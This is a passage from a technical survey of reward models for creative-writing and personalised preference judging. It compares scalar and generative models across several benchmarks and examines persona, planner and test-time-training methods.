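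The Chinese rows differ from each other and may be sound. AceMath scored 53.5%, with a margin of error of 4 points, which puts it second among the four scalar models and ahead of both Skywork models, which were trained on far more varied data. These results don't suggest that training on mathematics alone made a scalar model worse at judging creative writing, but the evidence is weak because all four models scored so close to chance that there was little room to do worse.

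### The 81.8% and a second measurement

Xu and colleagues also report scores for RM-R1 on WritingPreferenceBench, apparently for the English pairs, since their Skywork figures match the English ones above. They give 57.4% for RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B, close to the original 56.8%, but 59.8% for RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, 22 points below the original.

Either figure could be wrong. Xu and colleagues used the two models as baselines for their own reward model, which scored 63.2%, so they had little reason to look for settings that would raise RM-R1's score. Ying and colleagues do not mention shuffling the answers, and a fixed order might have favoured RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B. But 22 points is nearly twice the largest order effect Xu and colleagues found for that model on other tests.

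RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B's English script score in the original row, 85.9%, is also odd. The other six reward models' scores all fit a set of 23 pairs (78.3%, for example, is 18 out of 23), but 85.9% does not, because 19 out of 23 is 82.6% and 20 is 87.0%. The figure may be an average over several runs or another mistake. Until someone repeats the test and publishes the verdict on each pair, the 81.8% cannot support a conclusion about architecture. If 59.8% is right, the generative reward models average 59.7% in English and none of them beats RM-Mistral-7B.

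The two measurements also lead to different conclusions about mathematical training. The two 7-billion-parameter versions of RM-R1 have the same architecture, but RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B is built on a reasoning model descended from the mathematics-specialised Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B is built on a chat model that is not. In Ying and colleagues' figures, the version with the mathematical background is 25 points behind in English and 23 in Chinese, which would be the best evidence so far that mathematical training does harm. In Xu and colleagues' figures, it is only 2.4 points behind, which is within the margin of error of about 4 points.

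Even a confirmed 25-point gap would not isolate the effect of mathematical training, because only the version built on the chat model learned from worked examples of judging. The 14-billion-parameter version does better than the weaker 7-billion-parameter one in both languages, but the two differ in both size and mathematical background, since DeepSeek built the larger version's starting model on the general-purpose Qwen2.5-14B.

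### When the prompt states the taste

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) avoids the length problem by making each answer the right choice for a different prompt, instead of matching the answers' lengths. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four answers that differed in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. A language model then wrote a separate prompt to suit each answer. One task is to explain what armed robbery is. The terse, formal answer suits a lawyer who needs a precise definition for court documents, while the chatty one suits someone preparing a safety workshop for teenagers.

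Each answer is the right one for its own prompt and a wrong one for the other three. In every pair, each answer is therefore right equally often, so a model that always prefers longer, more formal or more fluent text scores exactly 50%. To do better, it has to use the prompt to identify what the user needs. RMGAP therefore tests whether a model can adapt to a stated need, not whether it can predict a particular person's unstated taste. Language models also checked the quality of the pairs, and people inspected a random 20%.

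The table gives pairwise accuracy in per cent on the writing tasks and on average over writing, chat, reasoning and safety.

| Model | How it scores answers | Writing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | scalar | 67.7 | 70.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | scalar | 63.5 | 64.7 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | scalar | 50.4 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | ranks all four | 65.6 | 69.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | probability of "YES" | 62.4 | 66.8 |
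| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | ranks all four | 53.1 | 58.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | mark from 1 to 10 | 33.0 | 43.8 |

The best scalar model on this test, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, matches a generative model almost thirty times its size. It scores 63.5% on writing here, compared with 53.1% in English on WritingPreferenceBench. The tests differ in other ways, but the result suggests that a scalar model can judge style reasonably well when its input specifies the desired style. RM-Mistral-7B, however, had the highest English score of any scalar model on WritingPreferenceBench but performs at chance on this test.

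Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct appears three times with the same weights, and its score on writing varies by 29 points depending on how it has to express its judgement. Much of this variation comes from ties. A model that gives marks from 1 to 10 often gives two answers the same mark, and Zhou and Li count a tie as an error. If 40% of pairs tie and the model is right on 55% of the rest, its accuracy is 0.6 × 55% = 33%. Counting ties as errors favours scalar models, which almost never give two answers the same score. Ties are also rare with the "YES" method, which scores an answer by the probability the model assigns to calling it good.

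Zhou and Li wrote three versions of each prompt with the same meaning to test whether phrasing affects the models' judgements. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B ranked the four answers the same way for all three versions 58% of the time, compared with 16% for Qwen3-235B. Consistency alone doesn't show that a model judges well, since a model that ignored the prompt would be perfectly consistent and 50% accurate. The two models have almost the same accuracy, though, so Qwen3-235B's judgements depend much more on wording that should not matter.

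The scalar models were trained as reward models, whereas the generative ones were general language models instructed to judge. RMGAP also includes no trained reasoning reward model such as RM-R1, so these results don't show that scalar models are better by design.

### Training both kinds on the same pairs

In the main part of Long-form RewardBench, a model picks the best of four long answers, so guessing scores 25%. The mathematics tasks use pairs, so guessing there scores 50%. The best scalar model scores 74.9% overall and the best generative one, GPT-4.1, scores 74.6%. On writing, the best scalar model scores 83.1% and the best generative one 79.4%, a difference within the margin of error of about 6 points for 328 tasks. Generative models have a clear lead only on mathematics (90.2% to 78.7%), where they can work through a solution before judging it.

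These writing scores measure agreement with other language models. GPT-4o wrote the criteria and scored the answers, and Gemini 2.5 Pro confirmed the winners. When Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to pick the best of the four answers directly, it chose the labelled winner only 56.9% of the time, so the labels depend heavily on the scoring procedure. The winning answers are also longer than the losing ones, averaging 2,779 tokens (words or pieces of words) against 2,090.

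In a separate experiment, Huang and colleagues trained scalar and generative models on the same 30,000 pairs, divided into four groups by answer length. The scalar models did about equally well whichever group they were trained on. The generative models did better after training on longer answers, and those built on Qwen did much better than those built on Llama, even though they shared the same design.

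*LitBench* (2026) provides the most useful comparison because its labels come from people. It contains pairs of stories that Reddit users wrote for the same prompt, and the story with more votes counts as preferred. A scalar and a generative reward model trained on 43,827 such pairs each picked the preferred story in 78% of 2,480 test pairs, compared with 73% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best general-purpose judge. The generative model was less accurate when its training also included reasoning written by another model.

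Written reasoning can make a judge more accurate, depending on how the judge is trained. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained Qwen3 models to judge stories, some giving only a verdict and others reasoning first. The models learned from the verdicts of a large Qwen3 model that agreed with 79% of LitBench's labels. At 4 billion parameters, a reasoning judge scored 60.0% without training, 64.7% after imitating a larger model's reasoning and 83.2% after reinforcement learning. At every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the reasoning judges were more accurate than those that gave only a verdict.

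The order usually reversed when the judges were used to train policy models. In seven of eight matched settings, the policy model trained with a verdict-only judge wrote better stories, as rated by the same large model. That model also gives verdicts without reasoning, which may have biased its ratings towards policy models trained with similar judges, and the two kinds of judge were themselves trained differently. Still, the result suggests that a reward model should not be chosen only by its accuracy on fixed pairs.

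Scalar models can learn as much about shared taste as generative models can from the same human labels, and there is no good evidence that they are unsuited to subjective judgement. Individual taste could be different, since Jia and colleagues' model that read both answers together used a user's criteria much better than their model that scored each answer separately. But a model can read both answers together without writing its verdict as text, because developers can also train an output layer to compare two answers at once.

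## Supplying information about the user

A reward model given Ruth's history has to infer what she wants from this particular answer, then judge the candidates by that criterion. It can do one of these steps well and the other badly, and its overall accuracy does not show which step went wrong.

Ma and colleagues give an example from a question-and-answer website in which a doctoral student asks, "Bored with PhD - should I tell my supervisor?" The student's earlier posts are about talking to the supervisor, losing interest in the research, wanting to bring in computing, and struggling with motivation.

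Inference turns those posts into criteria for the new answer. Here the right criteria are known because the student also wrote a longer description of the question, which the model does not see. That description yields five criteria: how the supervisor's guidance affects motivation, how the proposed methods compare, how to talk to the supervisor, whether there is a middle ground, and what happens to productivity and data collection.

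Application checks each candidate against the criteria. Answer A recommends an open conversation with the supervisor and a proposal to move towards a newer field that excites the student. Answer B recommends moving towards the newer field or towards computing, but never says whether to talk to the supervisor. Salemi and Zamani (2025), in *LaMP-QA*, grade answers by giving 0, 1 or 2 points for each of m criteria, halving the points and averaging:

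score(y) = (1/m) × Σ points(y, criterion) / 2

A might get 2, 1, 2, 2 and 1 points, for a score of 0.8, and B might get 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0, for a score of 0.2, so A correctly wins.

Suppose the inference step had chosen the interest in computing as the only criterion. B would win because it mentions computing and A does not, and this verdict would be wrong even though the criterion was applied correctly.

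### Answers written to meet or avoid the criteria

Personalized RewardBench, the benchmark that contains this example, has 2,830 pairs of answers, each for a different user. The questions come from LaMP-QA and cover arts and entertainment, lifestyle and personal development, and society and culture. Salemi and Zamani took them from the website StackExchange, using the title of each post as the question. Gemini 1.5 Pro then read the description below the title and listed the points that the asker wanted covered, about five per question. Human raters gave a sample of 100 of these lists an average score of 4.9 out of 5.

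The criteria therefore come from what the user wrote about the current question, not from the user's history. Neither study measured how many of the criteria even a perfect reader could infer from earlier posts. The criteria are also mostly about content. For example, "communication with supervisor" describes what this student needs to know this week, not a lasting preference like Ruth's for short answers.

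Gemini-3-Flash wrote both answers to each question, in at most 100 words, with ten of the user's earlier posts in its prompt. The prompt for the preferred answer listed the criteria as points the user expected, while the prompt for the rejected answer listed them as points to avoid. Five annotators divided the pairs among themselves and rated every answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers regenerated the answers that drew complaints. The table gives the range of average ratings across the three subject areas.

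| Quality | Preferred answers | Rejected answers |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 4.94–4.99 | 4.55–4.72 |
| Relevance | 4.97–4.99 | 4.50–4.63 |
| Helpfulness | 4.89–4.97 | 4.30–4.55 |
| Meeting the user's criteria | 4.84–4.93 | 1.44–1.49 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that the answers differ only in personal fit. Most of the difference is in personal fit, but the rejected answers also score 0.3 to 0.7 points lower on the general qualities, including helpfulness. This is hard to avoid when a criterion overlaps with the question. An answer to "should I tell my supervisor?" that must avoid the subject of talking to the supervisor cannot answer the question, and anyone can see that without knowing the student. Some of the gap may also be a halo effect, since the same annotator marked an answer down for missing the criteria and rated its helpfulness.

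### What the 75.94% measures

Ma and colleagues present the best model's score of 75.94% as evidence that reward models struggle with personalisation. But the models in their main table were not given the user profile, so these results cannot show how well a model uses information about the user.

The 75.94% is Gemini-3-Flash's score on lifestyle questions. Its accuracy over all 2,830 pairs is 74.8%, compared with 71.4% for InternLM2-7B-Reward, 68.8% for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B and 67.6% for RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B. These scores are surprisingly high for models given no information about the user. Ma and colleagues attribute them to the overlap between personal criteria and general good sense, as in the supervisor example. The rejected answers are also of lower general quality, which must raise the scores too.

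The answers also contain parts of the user's profile, so a model that judges without the profile still receives some of it. Both answers to the doctoral student begin "Given your history of" and cite details from earlier posts, because Gemini-3-Flash had those posts in its prompt.

Style may contribute too. Ma and colleagues trained two style-only classifiers, one on the frequencies of 150 function words such as "the" and "of", the other on measures such as length and punctuation. The classifiers were right 61 to 65% of the time on users left out of training. The researchers conclude that style cannot reliably separate the answers, but several reward models score close to 65%. The description also suggests that the classifiers judged answers one at a time. If so, a classifier that is right 65% of the time would pick the preferred answer from a pair about 71% of the time, assuming independent,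 normally distributed scores.

The reward models, unlike the classifiers, were not trained on these pairs, so they may not have used the same cues. When Qwen2.5-32B reworded every answer, the accuracy of six scalar models changed by at most 2.1 points, which suggests that exact wording matters little. However, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scores 62.0% on the original answers in this check, while its three scores in the main table average 68.5%, and this difference is unexplained.

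*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) provides the clearest evidence that a model can improve its ranking in this table without personalising anything. In its system, a generator reads the prompt and candidate answers and writes weighted yes-or-no criteria, and a verifier checks each answer against them. The generator, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, was trained on general preference rankings and received no user profile. Training raised the system's accuracy on Personalized RewardBench from 53.7% to 73.3% with a 30-billion-parameter verifier, and it reached 75.5% with a 235-billion-parameter verifier. Part of the rise probably comes from fewer ties, which seem to count as errors, but the final score matches Gemini-3-Flash's.

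### From history to criteria

When Ma and colleagues gave the models the user's ten most relevant earlier posts, accuracy fell below the level without a profile. The researchers attribute the drop to a mismatch with training, since reward models learn from prompts and answers, not from old posts about other matters. The amount of text may also matter. Descriptions on the site average roughly 150 words, so ten posts could run to 1,500 words, compared with 200 for the two answers.

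A planner does the inference separately. It is a language model that reads the question and the earlier posts and writes a list of criteria, which the reward model then receives in place of the posts. Salemi and Zamani, who introduced the method for writing answers, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on LaMP-QA's training questions, where the right criteria are known. The loss is the usual one for language models:

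loss = −Σ log P(next token of the list | list so far, question, posts)

Ma and colleagues trained a planner in the same way. With the planner's criteria in the prompt, the reward models regained the accuracy they had lost with the raw posts and often exceeded the baseline without a profile. The reward models were not trained further, so how the information is presented to them matters a great deal.

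The planner could probably be improved. To save money, Salemi and Zamani used a smaller model to extract the criteria for the 24,333 training questions, and it found about three per question instead of five. A planner trained on those lists will tend to write lists too short for the test.

A comparison with a planner that reads only the question is also missing. Such a planner could learn what people generally want when they ask about supervisors, and this alone might improve a reward model's accuracy. Salemi and Zamani's results for writing answers suggest that the history does contribute something. They gave the planner zero to ten earlier posts, and the answers met more of the criteria as the number of posts grew. The table shows average scores, from 0 to 1 by the formula above, for three models that wrote answers.

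| Model writing the answer | No history | Another user's history | Own history | Own history and planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.327 | 0.281 | 0.400 | 0.457 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.416 | 0.347 | 0.428 | 0.453 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.468 | 0.374 | 0.471 | 0.534 |

GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B benefit from the planner's criteria but hardly at all from the user's raw history. Another user's history lowers all three scores compared with no history. The planner is still a standard baseline on LaMP-QA, for example in *Rubric-Aware On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Personalization* (2026).

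Language models make recognisable errors when they infer facts about users from real conversations. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, had a language model extract lasting facts from users' chatbot conversations, and human annotators judged whether the conversations supported them. Of the facts the annotators were unsure about, 54% were overgeneralisations, such as "is learning French" from a single request for a translation. Another 16% mistook details of the task for facts about the user, as when the model credited a user with five years of marketing experience because a fictional cover letter mentioned it.

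Models also have trouble choosing which facts about a user are relevant. Zhang and colleagues' annotators considered about 20% of a user's attributes relevant to a new prompt, while five language models selected 40 to 60%. An untrained Qwen3-4B model selected a user's creativity as relevant to a simple factual question. Reinforcement learning on the human judgments raised the share of its selections that people agreed with from 27% to 61%, while much larger general models all scored below 40%. This supports specialised training for the inference step, though not necessarily for the reward model.

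One remedy for overgeneralisation is to test each inferred criterion against the person's past writing. *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* (Qiu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) keeps a criterion only if a large enough share of the user's earlier texts satisfies it. The strictest version requires all of them to, so if Ruth wrote four short emails and one long one, "keeps it under three sentences" would fail. Criteria that everyone's texts satisfy, such as "writes in full sentences", would pass but wouldn't distinguish Ruth from other users. The researchers therefore also train the model to produce criteria on which the user's own text scores higher than imitations, which again treats what people write as evidence of what they like.

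### With the true criteria

Ma and colleagues gave Gemini-3-Flash the user's profile and true criteria. Its accuracy rose to 97.8% on arts, 99.1% on lifestyle and 98.6% on society, or 98.5% overall. The same general-purpose model, with unchanged weights, had scored 74.8% without either. The profile is unlikely to explain the gain, since raw profiles lowered reward models' accuracy. On this benchmark, the model can therefore apply criteria almost perfectly but lacks the criteria themselves, which suggests that the bottleneck is inferring them.

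A rough calculation shows how good the inference would have to be. If a planner finds the right criteria for a share q of the pairs and nothing useful for the others, Gemini-3-Flash's accuracy would be

q × 98.5 + (1 − q) × 74.8

To reach 90%, q would have to be 0.64. Misleading criteria would raise the required q, because they could push accuracy on the remaining pairs below 74.8%.

However, the 98.5% makes the model look better than it is, because the way the pairs were made lets almost any competent model choose correctly. Gemini-3-Flash wrote the preferred answers from these same criteria and the rejected ones to avoid them, so a model given the criteria only has to notice which answer covers the listed topics. Qwen2.5-32B, from a different developer, scored each answer separately against the criteria and put the preferred one higher in 2,759 of the 2,830 pairs (97.5%), so the high score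 is not mainly due to Gemini recognising its own work.

Qwen2.5-32B does much worse on pairs in which both answers are honest attempts. Salemi and Zamani showed people two answers to each of 100 LaMP-QA questions, one written with the planner's help and one written with only the user's earlier posts, and asked which better met the need in the user's description. Qwen2.5-32B, scoring by the true criteria, chose the same answer as the human raters in 73% of cases, give or take about 9 points. Because it was given the criteria, mistakes in inferring them cannot explain the shortfall. Some of it reflects disagreement among the raters, but applying the criteria is clearly harder when both answers cover part of what the user wants, as a policy model's answers usually do.

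Zhang and colleagues also found that models had trouble applying information about the user. They gave five recent models only the user attributes that people had judged relevant, but annotators found 54.6% of the personalised answers no better than generic ones. Several open models, acting as judges, gave higher scores to answers that explicitly mentioned a user's attribute ("Given your interest in machine learning..."), which made no difference to the annotators.

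Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on the human ratings, but the models' scores reached a correlation of only about 0.3 with those ratings. The models were small and learned from at most 1,101 judgments. The annotators were also rating on behalf of other people, and their ratings correlated with one another at only 0.33. The result is therefore weak evidence about what a reward model could do with plenty of ratings from the users themselves.

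### The fine-tuned personalised models

Personalized RewardBench includes five methods for building personalised reward models, fine-tuned on Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. PAL represents each user as a mixture of a few typical sets of preferences, and VPL represents the user by a hidden variable. GPO learns group preferences from a few examples and takes a description of the user as an extra input. SynthesizeMe writes a persona, and the Bradley-Terry version is an ordinary scalar reward model with user information added. The table gives percentage accuracy over all pairs, averaged from the scores for the three subject areas.

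| Method | 3B, no persona | 3B, persona | 8B, no persona | 8B, persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 70.5 | 68.6 | 59.3 | 61.2 |
| SynthesizeMe | 69.4 | 67.2 | 60.3 | 59.9 |
| GPO | 64.0 | 66.4 | 64.8 | 65.7 |
| VPL | 55.0 | 56.3 | 64.7 | 66.9 |
| PAL | 58.8 | 52.9 | 50.0 | 55.7 |

None of the specialised models beats InternLM2-7B-Reward, a general-purpose model with no profile, and the best result comes from a version without a persona. This is weak evidence against specialised models because the test does not suit them. They usually learn about a user from several past choices, but here each user has one question and no recorded choices. Ma and colleagues therefore had to adapt the methods, for example by having PAL predict a new user's mixture from five earlier posts.

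The training data also differed from the test data. The models were trained on the small set of Chatbot Arena pairs that Ryan and colleagues had filtered for personal taste, using personas that a language model had written from each user's earlier questions. They were then tested on judging StackExchange answers by kinds of criteria that were absent from the training data. With so little training data, the results are erratic, and the 3-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model outscores its larger counterpart by 11 points.

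Even the effect of the persona is uncertain. In the Bradley-Terry and SynthesizeMe versions labelled as having no profile, the model still received some user context, to which the persona was then added. The difference between the columns with and without the persona therefore understates what user information contributes, if it contributes anything.

### From accuracy to better answers

Ma and colleagues also checked whether accuracy on their benchmark predicts how much a reward model improves a policy model's answers. They used each of six scalar reward models to pick the best of 16 answers from a small Qwen2.5 model and, separately, to train that model by reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-32B then scored the answers against the users' true criteria. The table ranks the six reward models from 1 (best) to 6.

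| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy | Best of 16 | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Skywork-V2-8B | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Skywork-V2-1B | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Skywork-V2-3B | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| InternLM2-20B | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 6 | 2 | 2 |

Spearman's rank correlation for n models is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. For best of 16, the squared differences add up to 26, so the correlation is 1 − 156/210, or 0.26. For reinforcement learning it is 0.37. If six models were ranked at random, the correlation would be at least 0.26 about a third of the time and at least 0.37 about a quarter of the time. The least accurate model, InternLM2-1.8B, ranks second for both best of 16 and reinforcement learning.

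Ma and colleagues call the benchmark a faithful predictor of downstream performance. It identifies the best model and does better than the two older personalised test sets they compare it with, whose correlations range from 0.03 to 0.14. They also point out that each accuracy is based on roughly a thousand pairs per subject area. That makes the individual accuracies precise, but the correlation is still based on only six models.

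Training without the drift term also weakens the reinforcement learning results, because the policy model could then exploit errors in the reward model. On arts questions, training with InternLM2-20B lowered the policy model's score from 0.123 to 0.007. The ranking may partly reflect which reward models happened to avoid such a collapse.

### When the persona is given

*PersonaFeedback* (Tao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the model an explicit persona, so the model doesn't have to infer one. The persona covers a person's background, personality and preferences, and the model is asked which of two answers suits that person better. The benchmark has 8,298 test cases built on 200 personas, which language models expanded from 20 real profiles. In 4,457 cases, the question was generated for the persona ("user-specific"), and in the other 3,841, it came from a public collection of chatbot conversations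 and fitted the persona ("general").

Nine people chose the better answer on the persona's behalf, judging both personal fit and helpfulness. Easy cases pair the chosen answer with one that is generic or does not fit the persona. Medium and hard cases compare more similar answers, and the annotators agreed less on the hard ones. The researchers dropped pairs with too little agreement. The labels come from humans, but they reflect what most people think would suit such a person, since nobody could ask the personas themselves.

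The table gives accuracy in per cent with the persona in the input.

| Model | Kind | Specific, easy | Specific, medium | Specific, hard | Specific, average | General, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | chat, reasoning | 91.8 | 77.5 | 68.6 | 77.7 | 82.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | chat | 90.6 | 76.5 | 69.1 | 77.2 | 83.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | chat | 81.4 | 63.4 | 62.0 | 67.3 | 76.2 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | reward model | 85.2 | 75.9 | 70.2 | 76.1 | 82.3 |
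| RM-Mistral-7B | reward model | 83.7 | 73.1 | 67.8 | 73.7 | 81.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | reward model | 74.7 | 72.2 | 67.6 | 70.3 | 78.3 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | reward model | 54.2 | 62.6 | 55.7 | 57.9 | 72.9 |

Tao and colleagues conclude that reward models do well on general questions but lag on user-specific ones. The best reward model trails o3-mini by 1.6 points on user-specific questions, but the gap comes mainly from easy cases, and the reward model is slightly ahead on hard ones. RM-Mistral-7B beats Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model of the same size, at every level. So general-purpose scalar models can judge fairly well what a described person would prefer, which is evidence against the idea that their architecture prevents this.

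The persona does not account for all of this. The researchers made some of the weaker answers by instructing a language model to reduce either personal fit or helpfulness, and a model without information about the user can detect a loss of helpfulness. Length or detail may also help in the easy cases. Tao and colleagues used another reward model to estimate how wordy each answer was, and the chosen answer was rated wordier in 84% of the easy user-specific cases.

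Chat and reasoning models were tested with the explicit persona, with passages retrieved from the persona's stored "memory" of posts and reviews, and with no user information, to see what the persona contributes. The explicit persona gave the best results throughout. Retrieved passages were mostly no better than no user information. In one case, a user from north-east China asked what to eat after skiing, and the retrieved passages covered a weight-loss diet but not where the user lived.

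This agrees with the planner results, where models also used a statement of what matters far better than raw traces of a person's life. *P-GenRM* (2026) reports that a persona inferred from a user's history makes scoring more accurate, and that the user's stated criteria improve accuracy further. But Tao and colleagues' answers were written from the explicit persona, which gives it an advantage similar to that of the true criteria in Personalized RewardBench. They also did not test reward models in the three settings.

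Finally, they trained small reward models on 3,632 ordinary preference pairs and 10,000 pairs in which GPT-4o-mini wrote the preferred answer with the persona and the rejected one without it. A Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters reached 74.0% accuracy overall, compared with 65.8% after training on the ordinary pairs alone. On user-specific questions, its accuracy rose by 29 points in the easy cases, where the contrast between answers resembles that in the persona training pairs, but by only 7 in the medium cases and 2 in the hard ones. A model could improve in this way by learning to pick whichever answer contains more personal detail, without comparing it with the persona.

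## Checking that the model uses the user's choices

A user's history can make a reward model more accurate even if the model learns nothing about what the user likes. The history contains the texts of past answers and labels showing which ones the user picked. Only the labels record the user's preferences, but the texts alone may help the model. Two checks can reveal this by changing the history while keeping the new question and its candidate answers the same.

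Label reversal swaps the chosen and rejected labels in the user's past pairs. Suppose Ruth chose the short answer in all four of her past pairs. After the reversal, her history describes someone who always chose the long answer. A model that uses her choices should now rank the longer of two new answers higher. A model that uses only the text of the past answers will keep its original ranking, because that text hasn't changed. The check works only on questions where the opposite history implies the opposite choice. If one of the new answers gets a boiling point wrong, for example, both Ruth and someone with the opposite preference would reject it.

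A user swap replaces Ruth's history with Tomas's but still tests the model on Ruth's choices. Accuracy should fall, especially on pairs where the two disagree, because a model that uses the history will predict his choice instead of hers. If accuracy does not fall, the model is not using anything specific to Ruth. A fall is harder to interpret, because it could also happen if Tomas's history covers different topics.

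### Reversing the labels

Wang and colleagues tested label reversal on reward models that used in-context learning, with four of a user's past pairs included in the prompt. All the users were constructed. UF-P-2 has one user who always prefers the answer rated higher for helpfulness and one who always prefers the answer rated higher for honesty. UF-P-4 adds one user who chooses by the instruction-following rating and one who chooses by the truthfulness rating. In PersonalLLM, each user's preferences come from a different weighted mix of ten existing reward models.

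The researchers reversed the labels in some of the four pairs. Because the constructed users follow known rules, the researchers could work out which reversals should change the prediction. They kept a reversal only if the altered history fitted at least one user's rules and every user it fitted preferred the opposite answer to the new question. In UF-P-2, this means the altered history must fit the other user.

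The flip rate is the share of these valid reversals that changed the model's prediction, counting only questions the model had initially answered correctly. It averaged 14.05%, so the models kept 85.95% of their initially correct predictions when they should have changed them. A model that guessed at random would have a flip rate of 50%. The much lower rate means the predictions depended mostly on something the reversal left unchanged.

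The models did use the history, however. On UF-P-2, adding it raised training accuracy from 48.4% to 97.1% for a small Qwen model and from 49.6% to 99.8% for a small Llama model. But on new questions, they scored only 53.3% and 51.9%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models relied on shortcuts in the text of the history, such as which questions the user had asked before.

Such a shortcut is easy because nearly every training example has its own combination of past pairs. The researchers sampled the four past pairs from a pool of 100, which allows about 3.9 million combinations, and UF-P-2 has only 7,516 training examples. A model could therefore memorise which answer wins for each combination without reading the labels, but this would not help it with new questions. One could test this explanation by removing the labels from the history and checking whether training accuracy still reaches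 97%.

Wang and colleagues instructed the models to pay explicit attention to the labels during both training and testing, but this did not solve the problem. For the Qwen model on UF-P-2, the flip rate rose from 6.8% to 9.0% and accuracy from 53.3% to 54.0%. On UF-P-4, the flip rate fell from 20.8% to 8.2% and accuracy from 60.5% to 58.8%.

### Writing the choices into the weights

The researchers' remedy, preference-aligned test-time training (P-TTT), removes each user's history from the prompt and instead uses it to adjust a small set of the model's weights for that user.

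A language model represents each token as a list of numbers. In each layer, one block expands this list into a longer one, k, and then multiplies k by a matrix W to bring it back to its original length. P-TTT adapts W in every sixth layer. Each user starts with the shared matrix W₀, and the method then works as follows:

1. The model reads a past prompt with the chosen answer and, separately, with the rejected answer. It keeps the list k at the last token of each, k⁺ for the chosen answer and k⁻ for the rejected one. Each list summarises the prompt and that answer.
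2. It updates the matrix: W ← W + η d (k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ. Here η is the step size, which Wang and colleagues set to 0.5, and d is a direction computed from v, the weights of the output layer that produces the score. The column d times the row (k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ gives a matrix of the same shape as W.
3. It repeats the update for each of the user's past pairs.
4. To score a new answer, it uses the adapted W at the answer's last token and W₀ at all the others.

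The update is one step of gradient descent on the loss d · Wk⁻ − d · Wk⁺, which falls as the chosen answer's output moves further along d than the rejected answer's. This loss is linear in W, so its gradient is −d(k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ, and the model can compute the update directly, without the backward pass that ordinary training requires. P-TTT scored answers 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast as the prompt method, which has to process the past pairs as part of its input.

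Before any of this, the developers train the whole model on many users' choices. They use the usual pairwise loss and compute the scores with each user's adapted weights. The model thus learns to produce lists k that make the update improve its predictions.

In a model with one adapted block, the history changes a new answer's score by

change = η (v · d) × Σ (k⁺ − k⁻) · k_new

where the sum runs over the past pairs. If v · d is positive, a new answer gains when its list resembles those of the chosen answers more than those of the rejected ones. Reversing a pair's labels turns k⁺ − k⁻ into k⁻ − k⁺. Reversing all of them therefore reverses the sign of the change and leaves its size the same.

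### An example in two dimensions

Suppose k has only two numbers, the first high for short answers and the second high for detailed ones. (Real lists are much longer, and their numbers don't have such simple meanings.) Let v and d both be (1, 0), so v · d = 1, and let η be 0.5. Ruth has made two choices.

| Past pair | k⁺ (chosen) | k⁻ (rejected) | k⁺ − k⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (0.9, 0.2) | (0.3, 0.8) | (0.6, −0.6) |
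| Second | (0.8, 0.5) | (0.4, 0.7) | (0.4, −0.2) |

The differences add up to (1.0, −0.8). Multiplying this sum by η and the column d gives a matrix with (0.5, −0.4) in its top row and zeros in its bottom row. The model adds this matrix to W₀.

For a new question, the short answer has k = (0.9, 0.1) and the long one has k = (0.2, 0.9). The short answer's score changes by 0.5 × 0.9 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.41, and the long answer's by 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.9 = −0.26. If the shared model scores them 0.50 and 0.80, the results are:

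| | Shared weights | Ruth's history | Labels reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| Long answer | 0.80 | 0.54 | 1.06 |
| Short minus long | −0.30 | 0.37 | −0.97 |

Ruth's history raises the gap by 0.67 and the reversed history lowers it by 0.67, so the prediction flips. But it would not flip if the shared model had favoured the short answer by 0.90. The gap would then be 1.57 with Ruth's history and 0.23 with the labels reversed, so the short answer would score higher both times. P-TTT's flip rate can therefore be below 100% even in a model with one adapted block. The measured rate was 77.8%, compared with 14.1% for the prompt method.

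### Results on constructed users

The table gives percentage accuracy on new questions. MRM is another method that adjusts a small number of weights for each user, starting from values chosen to adapt quickly.

| Method | UF-P-2 | UF-P-4 | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, user-blind | 49.9 | 58.4 | 48.8 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, history in the prompt | 53.3 | 60.5 | 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, MRM | 69.6 | 59.4 | 58.2 |
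| Qwen2.5-0.5B, P-TTT | 75.4 | 64.0 | 61.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, user-blind | 49.9 | 58.5 | 50.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, history in the prompt | 51.9 | 60.1 | 56.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MRM | 70.7 | 62.3 | 57.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, P-TTT | 74.5 | 64.6 | 62.5 |

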